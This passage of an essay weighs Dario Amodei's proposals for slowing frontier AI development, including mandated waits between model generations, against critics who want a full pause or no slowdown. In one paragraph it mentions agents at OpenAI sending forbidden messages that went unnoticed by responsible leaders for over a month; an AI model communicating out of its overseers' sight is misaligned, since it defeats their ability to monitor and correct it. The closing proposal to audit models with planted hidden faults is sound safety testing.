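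Amodei considered what developers would do with the extra time. He opposed a pause in 2023 because the models of that time could not deceive anyone or carry out plans, so studying them for such faults would have been like studying human psychology in bacteria. He called current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" and thought an extra year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the risk. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* lists what he would use the time for: more careful operations, alignment, interpretability and testing.

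This is an improvement on the arguments of 2023, since developers now have failures to study. They learned a good deal about how groups of agents behave from the attack on Hugging Face alone. But the four uses do not all produce the same kind of knowledge. More careful operations might have prevented the accidents of 2026, but they would not show whether the next model has harmful goals, whereas interpretability might. The comparison with bacteria also raises a problem, because researchers in 2028 may find that today's models were too simple to reveal the faults of theirs.

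In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, Amodei (2026) argued for laws that would force companies to slow down. He still called a complete stop infeasible and undesirable, because authoritarian states might get ahead and people would lose great benefits. Delay can also do irreversible harm. Amodei had mentioned in the September essay that his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later.

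Anthropic had meanwhile postponed the first stage of training its next model from November to January. Amodei said no incident had caused the delay. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, the company moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and fixed more than 18,000 internal security problems. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that smaller research projects continued, and that Anthropic would extend the delay if it was not satisfied with its progress by January. The Bulgarian article *Страх от загуба на контрол* reports that Anthropic also released two new models in November.

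Amodei also wants a law to slow the use of AI systems to build better ones. It would bar anyone from using a much more capable model to improve the next one for 60 to 90 days, except for safety work, and an agency could extend the wait. Anthropic is trying a voluntary 14-day version. The wait is meant to give human researchers time to examine the new model, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026).

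Suppose each generation of models takes 120 days to build and doubles in ability. If all progress stopped during a wait between generations, a 14-day wait would lengthen each doubling by 12 per cent and a 90-day wait by 75 per cent. The actual effect would be smaller, because developers would keep working with older models. With a longer doubling time, corrections can arrive later and still work.

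A 14-day wait looks too short to learn much. At OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incidents still had not heard about the agents' forbidden messages more than a month after staff first saw them. *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a repost on Freedom Bunker, a fairly unreliable site, reports that Amodei compares the waiting period to a control rod in a reactor. But Fermi's team had measured how strongly their rods affected the reaction, and nobody has comparably measured the effect of waiting 14 or 90 days.

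### Those who would stop and those who would not slow down

The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström thinks Amodei's plan is far too timid. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) imagines a car travelling at 90 kilometres per hour in thick fog somewhere near the Grand Canyon, and he wants the driver to stop. He first thought Amodei was proposing to slow to 50, but after reading about the 14 days he revised that to 85.

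Whether slowing down is enough depends on how far the driver can see. With a reaction time of one second and good brakes, a car needs about 70 metres to stop from 90 kilometres per hour, 63 metres from 85 and 28 metres from 50. If the driver can see 30 metres ahead, slowing from 90 to 50 is enough, but slowing to 85 barely helps. In Häggström's fog the driver can hardly see a hand, so no useful speed is safe. Häggström and Amodei therefore disagree mainly about how much warning would come from tests.

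Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project doubts that a year or two would teach researchers enough. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026), he argues that making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than America's lead over China, and so probably requires an international agreement. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and resume slowly only if the negotiations failed. Amodei's own figures support part of Lifland's argument, since he puts the American lead at rarely more than 6 to 12 months, less than the year or two he hopes to gain.

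thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, accepts that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems, but objects that Amodei asserts rather than argues that careful work will make later risks small. Two American politicians have proposed a stricter law. According to SMARTmania's *Šéf Anthropicu varuje*, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would ban superhuman AI and halt work on advanced models until a new federal regulator exists. A regulator could make learning more likely, but its creation would not itself show that a model is safe.

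Opponents of slowing down mostly talk about who would gain from it. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected the September plan, saying "whoever wins AI wins", and that China's *Global Times* called it an attempt to hold back Chinese AI and preserve an American monopoly. According to Freedom Bunker, Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, complained that Amodei had written pages about aligning AI and nothing about aligning the officials who would control it. Le Pogam also expects that regulating the largest companies would let them write the rules. Meanwhile, Google released four new models between mid-October and 18 November.

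These critics dispute how much harm waiting would do. In the invented example, perfect information is worth 5, so anyone who thinks the harm from losing the lead would exceed 5 should refuse to wait, even if the delay would reveal everything. Better alignment research would not change that person's mind, but a reliable way to verify that rivals had slowed down might, because it would make waiting less harmful.

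Some of them could also reply, as Wildavsky did, that people learn more from using a technology than from delaying it. That is often true when the developer can withdraw the model, but it is much less convincing for the step Amodei wants to slow, in which each model helps build a more capable one before anyone has finished examining it.

Amodei would also let regulators block models that pass certain thresholds of ability without matching improvements in safety, but Diario TI notes that he proposes no values for those thresholds. A developer could test whether a delay is likely to be informative by having auditors spend the proposed 14 or 90 days on models in which another team had planted hidden faults, and counting how many they found. If they found fewer than one in five, a wait of that length would not be worthwhile even with the favourable figures in the invented example. Finding most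 of them would make the case for waiting much stronger, at least for faults like the planted ones.
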